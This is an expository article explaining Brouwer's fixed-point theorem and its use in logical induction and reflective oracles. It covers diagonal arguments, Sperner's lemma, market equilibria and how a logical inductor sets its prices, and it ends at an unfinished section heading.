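# Brouwer's and Kakutani's fixed-point theorems in logical induction and reflective oracles

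## Why self-referential definitions need a fixed point

A fixed point of a map f is a point x such that f(x) = x. Brouwer's theorem gives conditions under which a continuous map must have a fixed point. Shizuo Kakutani extended it to set-valued maps, which send each point to a set of values instead of a single value. Economists have long used both theorems to show that games and markets have equilibria.

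Since 2013 the theorems have also been used in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision makers. Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Two of MIRI's constructions, logical inductors and reflective oracles, depend on the theorems. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Both definitions are circular, because the right answers depend on what the machines do, and what the machines do depends on the answers. There may be nothing that satisfies a circular definition, and a fixed-point theorem is one way to prove that something does.

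### The map x to 1 − x

The map that sends x to 1 − x swaps 0 and 1, so it has no fixed point on the set {0, 1}. On the interval [0, 1], the equation x = 1 − x has exactly one solution, so the map has a single fixed point at x = 1/2.

Suppose that a predictor must announce whether a certain program will output 1 or 0, and that the program reads the announcement and outputs the opposite. A correct announcement would be a fixed point of the map that swaps 0 and 1. That map has no fixed point, so the predictor is always wrong, however much computing power it has. The prediction can match the program's behaviour if the predictor is allowed to randomise. If it announces 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. At x = 0.7 the program outputs 1 only 30% of the time, but at x = 1/2 the two probabilities are equal. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano,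 2015) uses a program of this kind as its first example of a paradox that an oracle can avoid by randomising.

They also describe a case where the contradiction arises without a program designed to defy predictions about itself. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code and can predict each other. If the first player chooses heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails, but then the first foresees that and also chooses tails, which contradicts the choice of heads. Following the predictions once around the loop swaps heads and tails, so this is again the map x to 1 − x on two values. The players also can't make their predictions by running each other's code, because each run would start a run of the other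 and neither would finish. Game theory's usual answer is to let both players randomise, choosing heads or tails with probability 1/2 each.

Allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 does not guarantee a fixed point. Suppose the program receives the number x itself, instead of a random announcement, and always outputs 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its probability of outputting 1 then jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2 and never equals x, so there is no fixed point even on the full interval. To handle such cases, a definition must either exclude the jump or tolerate it. Logical inductors exclude it by admitting only trading strategies that vary continuously with the prices. Reflective oracles tolerate it by permitting either answer when a probability is exactly at the threshold.

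### Machines, oracles and the halting problem

Stating precisely what no predictor can do requires a precise definition of a program. Alan Turing gave one in the 1930s, now called a Turing machine. It is a simple abstract device that carries out a finite list of instructions, and can be thought of as a program on a computer with unlimited memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* is a standard introduction. Each run of a Turing machine either halts after finitely many steps or goes on forever. A task is computable if some Turing machine completes it. Because the instructions form a finite text, one can encode them and give them as input to another machine, or to the same machine.

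A halting decider would be a machine H that takes the code of any machine A together with an input, and always returns "yes" if A halts on that input and "no" if it does not. Turing proved that no such machine exists. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) assumes that H exists and uses it to build a machine G. Given the code of a machine A, G runs H to determine whether A halts on its own code. If H returns "no", G halts. If H returns "yes", G enters an endless loop. When G is given its own code, it therefore halts exactly when H returns "no" about G, which a correct H does exactly when G does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. If h is H's answer about G, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then G's actual behaviour is 1 − h. A correct h would have to be a fixed point of the map h ↦ 1 − h, which has none on {0, 1}.

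The name "diagonal argument" comes from a table with a row for every machine and a column for every machine's code. Each cell shows whether the row's machine halts on the column's code. If the first machine halts on its own code, the second does not, and the third does, then G loops on the first code, halts on the second and loops on the third. G differs from every row in the diagonal cell, where that row meets the column for its own machine's code, so G has no row in a table that was supposed to list every machine.

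The argument rules out only a decider that always returns an answer. It is easy to build a machine that simulates A and reports "yes" when A halts, but that machine never returns an answer when A runs forever.

A halting oracle does not remove the obstacle. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also query an external device, the oracle, and continue with the answer. The oracle need not be computable. A halting oracle correctly answers whether any ordinary Turing machine halts, and such an oracle can exist without contradiction. But machines that consult it are not ordinary Turing machines, and the recipe for G works for them too, so none of them can decide halting for all the others. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a halting oracle therefore does not solve the problem for the two players of Matching Pennies, because once both have access to it, each faces an opponent that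 the oracle does not cover.

The players would need an oracle that can answer questions about the machines that consult it. Because of the contrarian program, no such oracle can always give a definite and correct yes or no. *Reflective Oracles* therefore lets the machines flip coins with any rational probability of heads, and lets the oracle answer some questions at random.

### Formal theories and the diagonal lemma

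The same pattern appears in logic, with sentences in place of programs. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a machine must be able to check whether a given text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out its axioms, which govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic also has induction axioms, which say that if a property holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next, then it holds of all numbers. There is one induction axiom for each formula, so there are infinitely many, but a machine can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

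Every sentence of Peano arithmetic is about numbers. Kurt Gödel gave each formula a code number, which turns facts about formulas into facts about numbers. Arithmetic can then express "the formula with code n is provable" as a property of n.

The diagonal lemma is the theorem that for every property A expressible in arithmetic there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ stands for the code number of D and the double arrow means "if and only if". The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses nothing beyond substitution. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x has property A". This formula has a code of its own. Real codes are enormous, but suppose it is 52, and let D be the sentence B(52). Unpacked, D is the claim that the sentence obtained by putting 52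 into formula number 52 has property A. Formula number 52 is B(x), and putting 52 into it produces B(52), which is D. Substitution of this kind is a calculation with numbers that the theory can carry out, so the theory proves that D is equivalent to the claim that D has property A. No phrase like "this sentence" occurs in D. It refers to itself only in the sense that it is provably equivalent to a statement about its own code number, and for mathematical purposes that is enough.

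The lemma always gives a sentence, but assigning that sentence a truth value can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a consistent theory that includes arithmetic had a truth predicate T, so that it proved φ ↔ T(⌜φ⌝) for every sentence φ. Applying the lemma to the property "not T" gives a liar sentence λ, with λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), where ¬ means "not". The two equivalences together yield T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction. So no such theory has a truth predicate of this kind, which is Alfred Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the liar sentence's value t would have to satisfy t = 1 − t, which neither 0 nor 1 does.

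Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the contradiction. The lemma then yields a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. A sentence can be true without being provable, so the two values that had to be equal in Tarski's argument can differ here.

### Three meanings of "fixed point"

Logicians also call the diagonal lemma the fixed-point lemma, and they call D a fixed point of A. The sentence D is fixed only up to provable equivalence, because D and A(⌜D⌝) are different strings of symbols.

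In provability logic, a fixed point is a formula that solves an equation. The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Martin Löb, adds to propositional logic an operator □, read here as "it is provable that". One such equation requires p to be equivalent to ¬□p, "p is not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the solution ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so the formula expresses the theory's consistency. This solution doesn't contain p, so it is not self-referential. Such a solution exists, and is unique up to provable equivalence, whenever the formula that p must be equivalent to is modalized in p, which Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, defines as having every occurrence of p inside a box.

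A fixed point of a map f is a point that f leaves exactly in place or, if f is set-valued, a point x that belongs to f(x). The point may be a number, a list of prices or a complete table of an oracle's answer probabilities. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems give conditions that guarantee at least one fixed point, but they don't provide a formula for finding it. There may also be several. For example, the map that squares each number from 0 to 1 fixes both 0 and 1, and neither theorem gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

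The modal result, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, is the oldest of these constructions. In March 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft on probabilistic truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. Although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a function for its own subjective probabilities. Reflective oracles followed in 2015. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published the first algorithm for a logical inductor in *Logical Induction* (2016).

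### Continuous, convex and compact

The topological theorems apply only under conditions, and three words recur in them.

A map is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that whenever a sequence of inputs approaches a point, the outputs approach the output at that point. For example, a dimmer changes a light's brightness continuously as its knob turns. The program that flips its output at x = 1/2 is discontinuous there, like an ordinary light switch.

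A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A filled disc is convex, but a thin ring is not, because the segment between opposite points of the ring crosses the hole. A quarter turn of the disc leaves its centre fixed, while the same turn of the ring moves every point. The set of the two values 0 and 1 is compact, in the sense defined next, and every map on it is continuous, but it is not convex because it lacks the points between 0 and 1. Replacing yes-or-no answers with probabilities adds those points.

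In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. Bounded means that it fits inside some ball of finite size, and closed means that it contains every point that a sequence of its members approaches. A disc with its rim is compact, but removing the rim makes it no longer closed, because points inside the disc can approach points on the missing rim. If a set is missing an edge, a map from the set to itself may have no fixed point. For example, halving maps the set of numbers greater than 0 and at most 1 into itself, but the only fixed point of halving is 0, which is not in the set.

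A reflective oracle has an answer probability for each of infinitely many questions, so an oracle is a point with infinitely many coordinates. In infinite dimensions, being closed and bounded is generally too weak a condition to make a set compact. A set in a metrizable space (one where some measure of distance determines which sequences converge) is compact if every sequence of points in the set has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … in the interval from 0 to 1 does not converge, but its subsequence 0, 0, 0, … converges to 0.

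## Brouwer's theorem and a proof by colouring triangles

Around 1910, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous map f from a nonempty compact convex set in n-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point x with f(x) = x. A point in n-dimensional space is a list of n numbers, so f(x) = x is a system of n equations in n unknowns. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this system has a solution, even when nobody knows how to find one. The map must send every point of the set to a point in the set. Adding 1 to every number in the interval [0, 1] is continuous, but it sends 1/2 to 3/2, outside the interval, and has no fixed point.

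### One dimension

On a line, the nonempty compact convex sets are the closed intervals. For a continuous f from [0, 1] to itself, let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f takes values between 0 and 1, g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. By the intermediate value theorem, g(x) = 0 for some x in [0, 1], and so f(x) = x.

The cosine (with angles in radians) is a convenient example. For x between 0 and 1, cos x lies between 0.54 and 1, so the cosine maps the interval into itself. Mark the grid points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and write "up" at a point if cos x is greater than x and "down" if it is smaller. The mark at 0 is "up" and the mark at 1 is "down", so two neighbouring grid points must have different marks. The change comes between 0.7 and 0.8, and finer grids narrow the gap:

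| Grid step | Last point marked "up", and its cosine | First point marked "down", and its cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7, 0.76484 | 0.8, 0.69671 |
| 0.01 | 0.73, 0.74517 | 0.74, 0.73847 |
| 0.001 | 0.739, 0.73914 | 0.740, 0.73847 |

The fixed point is about 0.739085. In two dimensions a map can move a point in many directions, so the proof needs three colours instead of two marks. It also needs a lemma to show that all three colours must meet somewhere.

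### Sperner's lemma

Emanuel Sperner published the lemma in his doctoral dissertation of 1928. Shapiro (2015), in *Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem*, uses it to prove the two-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem. Cut a large triangle into small ones, so that any two small triangles that touch share either a single corner or a whole side. Then colour every corner of every small triangle red, blue or yellow, following two rules:

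- The three corners of the large triangle have three different colours.
- A point on a side of the large triangle has one of the two colours at the ends of that side.

Points inside the large triangle can have any colour. Sperner's lemma is that an odd number of the small triangles have corners of all three colours, so there is at least one such triangle.

The proof works by counting red–blue edges, which are the sides of small triangles that join a red point to a blue point. Along the side of the large triangle from its red corner to its blue corner, the colour changes at each red–blue edge and nowhere else. The two ends of this side differ in colour, so it contains an odd number of red–blue edges. The other two sides contain none, because one has no blue points and the other has no red points. So the boundary of the large triangle contains an odd number of red–blue edges.

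We now count the red–blue edges of each small triangle and add up the counts. This counts every red–blue edge inside the large triangle twice, since two small triangles share it, and every one on the boundary once. The total is therefore an even number plus an odd number, which is odd. A three-coloured triangle contributes exactly one red–blue edge, a triangle with both red and blue corners but no yellow one contributes two, and any other triangle contributes none. Since the total is odd, the number of three-coloured triangles must be odd.

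Shapiro also gives a version of the argument that finds a three-coloured triangle. It treats the large triangle as a house, the small triangles as rooms and the red–blue edges as doors. A room has no doors, one door or two, and the rooms with exactly one door are the three-coloured triangles. A walk that enters from outside and continues for as long as it can without reusing a door either ends in a three-coloured room or leads back outside. Each walk that leads back outside uses two outer doors, and the number of outer doors is odd, so at least one walk from outside must end in a three-coloured room. Shapiro traces this method to a 1965 paper by Lemke, and notes that the economist Herbert Scarf and others later developed it into practical algorithms for approximating fixed points.

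### Colouring by the direction of movement

To connect the lemma with a map, write each point of the large triangle as three numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃), none of them negative, that add up to 1. The corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Let f be a map from the triangle to itself, and suppose that f moves every corner of every small triangle. (If it leaves one in place, that corner is a fixed point and the search is over.)

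Moving a point p changes its coordinates, but they still add up to 1, so at least one coordinate falls. Colour p red if the first coordinate falls, blue if the second does and yellow if the third does. If two coordinates fall, either colour will do.

This colouring always obeys Sperner's rules. At (1, 0, 0) the second and third coordinates are 0 and can't fall, so this corner is red, and similarly the other two corners are blue and yellow. On the side between the red and blue corners the third coordinate is 0, so no point there is yellow. The same reasoning covers the other sides. As Shapiro points out, the argument doesn't require f to be continuous.

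For example, let f send (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₂, x₃, x₁), which rotates the triangle by a third of a turn about its centre. Joining the midpoints of the three sides cuts the triangle into four. The midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 0) moves to (1/2, 0, 1/2), so its second coordinate falls and it is blue. Similarly, (0, 1/2, 1/2) is yellow and (1/2, 0, 1/2) is red. The middle triangle therefore has corners of all three colours, and it is the only one of the four that does. It contains the centre, which is the fixed point. The walk enters the small triangle at the red corner through the only outer door, then goes through that triangle's second door into the middle triangle.

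### From small triangles to a fixed point

In a three-coloured triangle, the map lowers the first coordinate at one corner, the second at another and the third at the remaining corner. If the triangle is small, its corners are close together, so a continuous map moves them in nearly the same way. No map can lower all three coordinates of a single point, because they always sum to 1, so the three corners must barely move.

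Shapiro makes this precise by choosing a small number ε and measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences of the coordinates. The small triangles are fine enough that the corners of each are less than ε/8 apart, and so are the points f sends them to. Let p be the red corner of a three-coloured triangle and q the blue one. The second coordinates of p and q differ by less than ε/8, and so do those of f(p) and f(q). Since f lowers the second coordinate at q, any rise in it at p is less than ε/4. Comparing p with the yellow corner gives the same limit for the third coordinate. The first coordinate falls at p, so the rises at p add up to less than ε/2. The falls must balance the rises, so f moves p by less than ε, which makes p an approximate fixed point.

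The last part of the proof turns approximate fixed points into an exact one. For each positive whole number n, let pₙ, qₙ and rₙ be the red, blue and yellow corners of a three-coloured small triangle of width less than 1/n. The points pₙ may not converge as n grows, but because the large triangle is compact, some subsequence of them converges to a point t in it. The corresponding qₙ and rₙ also converge to t, since they are within 1/n of pₙ.

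As the red corners approach t, their images approach f(t) because f is continuous. Since f lowers the first coordinate at every red corner, the first coordinate of f(t) is at most that of t. The two may be equal, because the decreases can shrink to zero. The blue and yellow corners give the same inequality for the second and third coordinates. Schoen (2021), in *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, completes the proof by comparing sums. No coordinate of f(t) is larger than the corresponding coordinate of t, and both sets of coordinates add up to 1, so none can be smaller. Hence f(t) = t.

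Schoen calls this proof "almost constructive". A finite search is enough to find a three-coloured triangle in each subdivision, but the proof gives no rule for choosing the convergent subsequence. This is one reason exact fixed points are difficult to compute.

He contrasts it with a classical proof by contradiction. Suppose a continuous map f of a disc to itself had no fixed point. For each point x, draw a line from f(x) through x to the rim. Sending x to the point where this line meets the rim would be a continuous map from the disc onto its rim that leaves every point of the rim in place. Topologists can show that no such map exists, since it would have to tear the disc. Given that fact, this proof is shorter, but it gives no indication of where the fixed point is.

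### Other shapes and higher dimensions

The theorem for triangles implies the theorem for any compact convex set S in the plane. Draw a triangle T large enough to contain S. For each point x of T, let c(x) be the point of S nearest to x. The map that sends x to f(c(x)) is continuous and takes T into itself, so it has a fixed point t. Since t equals f(c(t)), it lies in S. Therefore c(t) = t, and so f(t) = t.

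This step uses convexity, because a closed convex set always has exactly one point nearest to x, and that point varies continuously with x. In other sets, several points may be equally near, and it may be impossible to choose among them continuously.

In three dimensions the proof uses tetrahedra and four colours. The doors are triangular faces whose corners have three particular colours, and the two-dimensional lemma shows that the number of outer doors is odd. The same argument extends the proof from each dimension to the next. The possible lists of n prices between 0 and 1 form an n-dimensional cube, which is compact and convex, so the theorem applies to continuous maps from this cube to itself.

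### Dropping the hypotheses one at a time

The map that adds 1 to every number is continuous on the whole line but has no fixed point. The line is closed and convex but not bounded. The one-dimensional proof does not work here because the line has no right-hand end, where a map into the interval cannot move the point further right.

The compactness step fails for halving on the set of numbers greater than 0 and at most 1, which is not closed because it leaves out 0. Halving moves the point 1/n by only 1/(2n), so there are approximate fixed points of any accuracy, but they converge to 0, which is outside the set.

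A circle (the curve alone, without its interior) is closed and bounded but, like the thin ring, not convex. A quarter turn has no fixed points, even approximate ones, because it moves every point the same nonzero distance. The nearest-point construction fails at the centre because the centre is equally far from every point of the circle.

Let f be the earlier discontinuous map, which jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2. Every grid can still be marked "up" and "down", and the place where the marks change approaches 1/2 as the grid gets finer. But 1/2 is not a fixed point, because f(x) = 1 > x at every point to its left, while f(1/2) = 0, so the inequality f(x) > x fails at the limit.

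The theorem can also fail in infinitely many dimensions. The infinite sequences of numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 form a closed, bounded and convex set, the infinite-dimensional version of a ball. One continuous map from this ball to itself moves every entry of a sequence one place to the right and fills the empty first place with the nonnegative number that makes the squares add up to exactly 1. If a sequence were a fixed point, its squares would already add up to 1, so its new first entry would be 0. Each later entry would equal the one before it, so every entry would be 0, and the squares would add up to 0 instead of 1. The map therefore has no fixed point. The theorem fails here because the ball is not compact.

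Together, these conditions guarantee a fixed point, but none of them is necessary. The function f(x) = x/2 on the whole real line fixes 0, even though the line is unbounded. A filled crescent is not convex, but one can bend it into a disc without tearing it, so every continuous map from it to itself has a fixed point.

### Uniqueness and repeated application

Brouwer's theorem puts no upper limit on the number of fixed points. The identity map, for example, fixes every point. Sperner's lemma gives an odd number of small triangles with all three colours, but the number of fixed points can be even. Squaring on [0, 1] has exactly two, 0 and 1.

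The theorem also does not guarantee that applying the map repeatedly will lead to a fixed point. If the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)), ... converges, its limit is a fixed point because f is continuous, but the sequence may not converge. For example, the map x ↦ 1 − x sends 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.3 back to 0.7, so the sequence alternates forever. The corners of the turning triangle also cycle and never approach the centre. Repeated squaring always converges to a fixed point, but it converges to 0 from every starting point below 1 and reaches the other fixed point, 1, only if it starts there.

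Repeatedly applying the cosine leads to its fixed point. Starting at 1, the values are about 0.540, 0.858, 0.654 and 0.793, and after fifteen steps they are within 0.001 of the fixed point. This follows from Stefan Banach's contraction theorem of 1922. A map is a contraction if there is a constant q below 1 such that the distance between the images of any two points is at most q times the distance between the points. A space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually get and stay arbitrarily close together converges to a point of the space. By Banach's theorem, a contraction from a nonempty complete space to itself has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads to it from any starting point.

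To prove this, suppose the first step covers a distance d. Then the second covers at most qd, the third at most q²d, and so on. After n steps, the remaining steps cover at most qⁿd/(1 − q) in total, which shrinks towards 0, so the sequence converges. There can't be two fixed points, because the map would leave the distance between them unchanged, but a contraction must shrink it. On [0, 1] the cosine is a contraction with q about 0.84. Starting at 1, the formula guarantees an error below 0.001 after 47 steps, though 15 are enough.

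Banach's theorem requires neither compactness nor convexity, but few maps are contractions. Rotating a triangle and sending x to 1 − x both preserve distances, so neither is a contraction. The trading strategies in logical induction must be continuous in the prices, so Brouwer's theorem covers them. Banach's theorem generally does not, because there is no general limit on how sharply the strategies may respond to a small price change.

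### Equilibrium prices in economics

Economists use fixed points to show that a market has prices at which demand for no good exceeds supply. In the 1870s, Léon Walras described the economy as a system of equations relating supply and demand. Arrow and Debreu (1954) write in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that he gave no conclusive argument that the equations have a solution. The lecture notes *Brouwer's fixed point theorem* prove that they do in a simple case, where consumers only exchange goods they already own. Only the ratios between prices matter, so we can scale the prices to add up to 1, and with three goods the possible price lists form the triangle used above. Each consumer spends exactly what their own goods are worth. So at any prices, multiplying each good's excess demand (demand minus supply) by its price and adding the results gives 0, which is known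 as Walras's law.

Now take the map that raises the price of every good in excess demand and then scales all prices back to a total of 1. If demand varies continuously with prices, Brouwer's theorem gives a price list that this map leaves unchanged. If some good were in excess demand at those prices, the scaling would lower the price of any good that was not, unless that price was already 0. Since the prices don't change, every good with a positive price would have to be in excess demand, which contradicts Walras's law. So no good is in excess demand, and any good in excess supply has a price of 0.

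Arrow and Debreu proved a much more general result that includes production, and they said that they did not investigate whether the equilibrium is unique or stable. HET Website's *Fixed-Point Theorems*, a history of these methods in economics, credits the 1954 existence proofs with making Kakutani's theorem central, and dates the return of Brouwer's theorem to work by Lionel McKenzie in 1959 and Hirofumi Uzawa in 1962. The logical induction algorithm also obtains its daily prices from a fixed point of a price-adjustment map, with a trader's orders in place of the consumers' excess demand.

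## How a logical inductor sets its prices

A logical inductor revises its probabilities each day while a slower process produces proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements an agent has neither proved nor disproved.

Ordinary probability theory is little help with such statements. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues' example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because in logic everything implies a true statement. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit. The weaker logical induction criterion treats probabilities as prices and requires only that no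 efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

### Sentences as shares

One share of a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, traders can buy or sell any number of shares at that day's price, and they can sell shares they don't own. A trader who sells such a share of φ for 30 cents keeps the 30 cents and owes $1 if φ is true. A valuation assigns each sentence a number between 0 and 1, and a market is a computable sequence of valuations with rational values, one for each day.

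Many sentences are never proved or disproved, so the definition needs a way to value shares that may never pay out. It uses a deductive process, a computable list of established sentences that grows from day to day. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives. A world in which some difficult theorem is false can therefore remain plausible for a long time. The definition deliberately allows this because a machine can check the connectives for any finite set of sentences, but no machine can decide in general what is consistent with Peano arithmetic.

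A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, that a trader buys one share every day, and that the sentence appears on the list of theorems on day t. Before day t, the trader may be down by as much as (t − 1)/2 dollars. From day t on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is up n/2 dollars. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are limited while its gains grow without limit.

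A trader can also exploit a market through sentences that are never proved or disproved. In another example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the list contains "φ or ψ", at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader who could repeat this purchase indefinitely would exploit the market.

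A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a logical inductor. "Efficiently computable" means that a machine can write down the trader's strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, notes that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial. The criterion allows a trader to make a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as its gains never exceed some fixed amount.

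### The operations open to a trader

A trader submits formulas instead of fixed orders. Its strategy for day n names finitely many sentences and gives, for each of them, a formula for the number of shares to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formulas use only the following ingredients:

- The price of any sentence on any day up to and including today. A small change in prices changes this number by no more than the same small amount.
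- Rational constants, which don't vary at all.
- Sums and products. If two quantities approach limits, their sum and product approach the sum and product of those limits.
- The larger of two quantities, max(a, b). It switches from a to b only where they are equal, so it doesn't jump.
- The "safe reciprocal" 1/max(1, a). The ordinary reciprocal 1/a breaks down at a = 0, but max(1, a) is never below 1.

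A formula that combines continuous operations is continuous, so every order varies continuously with the prices. The exact list of operations is somewhat arbitrary, as Garrabrant and colleagues say. They need formulas that are continuous, short enough to write down in polynomial time, and expressive enough to pick out many kinds of mispricing. The listed operations can also express the smaller of two quantities, absolute values, and division by anything with a known positive lower bound.

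They are not enough to build "buy one share if the price is below 1/2, otherwise sell one", which jumps at 1/2. A trader can come close with the order

max(−1, min(1, 100 × (1/2 − x))),

where x is the price. This buys one share at any price up to 0.49, sells one from 0.51 upwards, and changes steadily in between. The restriction amounts to letting traders see prices only to a finite precision, although each trader can choose how fine that precision is.

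### The price-adjustment map

Today's orders depend on today's prices, so the market has to set prices at which it loses little on the orders they produce. Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a single trader whose strategy for the day involves k sentences. All other sentences get price 0, and the prices of earlier days are already known, so the orders depend only on the prices of these k sentences, each between 0 and 1. These prices form a valuation V, a point in a k-dimensional cube. T(φ) denotes the trader's order for φ at the prices V.

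The price-adjustment map, which the paper calls "fix", adds the order to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

The map raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever the trader sells. The paper concedes that adding a number of shares to a number of dollars is odd, but the units don't matter, because only the sign of an order decides whether a price stays where it is. Adding half the order, or ten times the order, would give a map with the same fixed points.

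The map is continuous because the orders are, and the cut-off keeps its values inside the cube, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point V. If the trader buys φ at these prices, then V(φ) + T(φ) is greater than V(φ), and the map can return it to V(φ) only by cutting it off at 1, so the price V(φ) must be $1. Similarly, if the trader sells φ, the price must be $0.

Neither kind of trade can make money. Let W be any world, with W(φ) = 1 if φ is true in W and W(φ) = 0 if it is false. The trader's gain from the day's trades in this world is the sum over all φ of

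T(φ) × (W(φ) − V(φ)).

If T(φ) is positive, V(φ) is 1 and the bracket is at most 0. If T(φ) is negative, V(φ) is 0 and the bracket is at least 0. If T(φ) is 0, so is the product. No term is positive, and hence

Σ T(φ) × (W(φ) − V(φ)) ≤ 0 in every world W.

The paper calls this result the Fixed Point Lemma. It covers all worlds, including those that break the rules of logic.

These prices need not literally clear the market, although Garrabrant and colleagues use that term when they say that a discontinuous strategy can leave no market-clearing prices. If a trader orders one share of φ at every price, the only fixed point is V(φ) = 1, and the trader still orders a share there. The market maker sells it that share for $1 and later pays back at most $1, so no other trader has to supply it. In the exchange economy of the previous section, a good could remain in excess supply at price 0, but no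 good could remain in excess demand. Here prices also have a ceiling, at which excess demand can remain.

### Three traders

A trader that deals in only one sentence might order 3 − 5V shares of it, where V is the price. It buys when the price is below 0.6 and sells when the price is above 0.6. At 0.6 it orders nothing, so 0.6 is a fixed point. This is the only fixed point, because the trader buys at price 0 and sells at price 1.

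Applying the map repeatedly doesn't lead to the fixed point, 0.6. Before the cut-off, the map sends V to 3 − 4V, so 0.5 goes to 1. From 1 the map gives −1, which the cut-off raises to 0, and from 0 it gives 3, which the cut-off lowers to 1. The price then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Starting close to the fixed point doesn't help, because each step multiplies the distance from 0.6 by four. For example, 0.61 leads to 0.56, then to 0.76, and then to 0.

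IssaRice's *Logical inductor construction*, a reader's notes on the proof, describes the same kind of loop for a procedure that raises the price when the trader buys and lowers it when the trader sells. One remedy is to take smaller steps. Adding only a tenth of the order gives the map V ↦ 0.3 + 0.5V, which takes 0.5 to 0.55, then 0.575, and on towards 0.6. But no step size suits every trader, because a steeper strategy needs a smaller step. With two sentences, no step size works for some strategies. For example, a trader could order 1/2 − V(ψ) shares of φ and V(φ) − 1/2 shares of ψ. The only fixed point has both prices at 1/2. Adding s times the order multiplies the distance from this point by √(1 + s²), which is greater than 1 for every s above 0, so the prices spiral outwards until they hit the edge of the square.

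A trader can also deal in both φ and its negation, for example by ordering 1 − V(φ) − V(¬φ) shares of each. This is a sensible strategy. If both prices are 0.4, the trader buys 0.2 shares of each for 16 cents in total and gets back 20 cents, because exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world. The prices at a fixed point can't add up to less than 1, because the trader would buy both sentences and both prices would have to be 1. They can't add up to more than 1 either, because the trader would sell both and both prices would have to be 0. If they add up to exactly 1, the trader orders nothing, so the fixed points form the whole segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). This trader's orders give no reason to prefer a price of 0.9 for φ over 0.1.

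Finally, suppose a trader buys one share of φ if the price is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise. Its price-adjustment map is the earlier example that jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, so no price is a fixed point or even close to one. At a price below 1/2, the trader gains more than 50 cents if φ is true, and at any other price it gains at least 50 cents if φ is false. If φ were true exactly when its own price was below 1/2, the trader would profit every time. The continuous version with the factor 100 orders nothing at 1/2, so its map has a fixed point there. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention letting traders submit a range of acceptable orders at a given price, which requires the set-valued maps of the next section.

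### The search for rational prices

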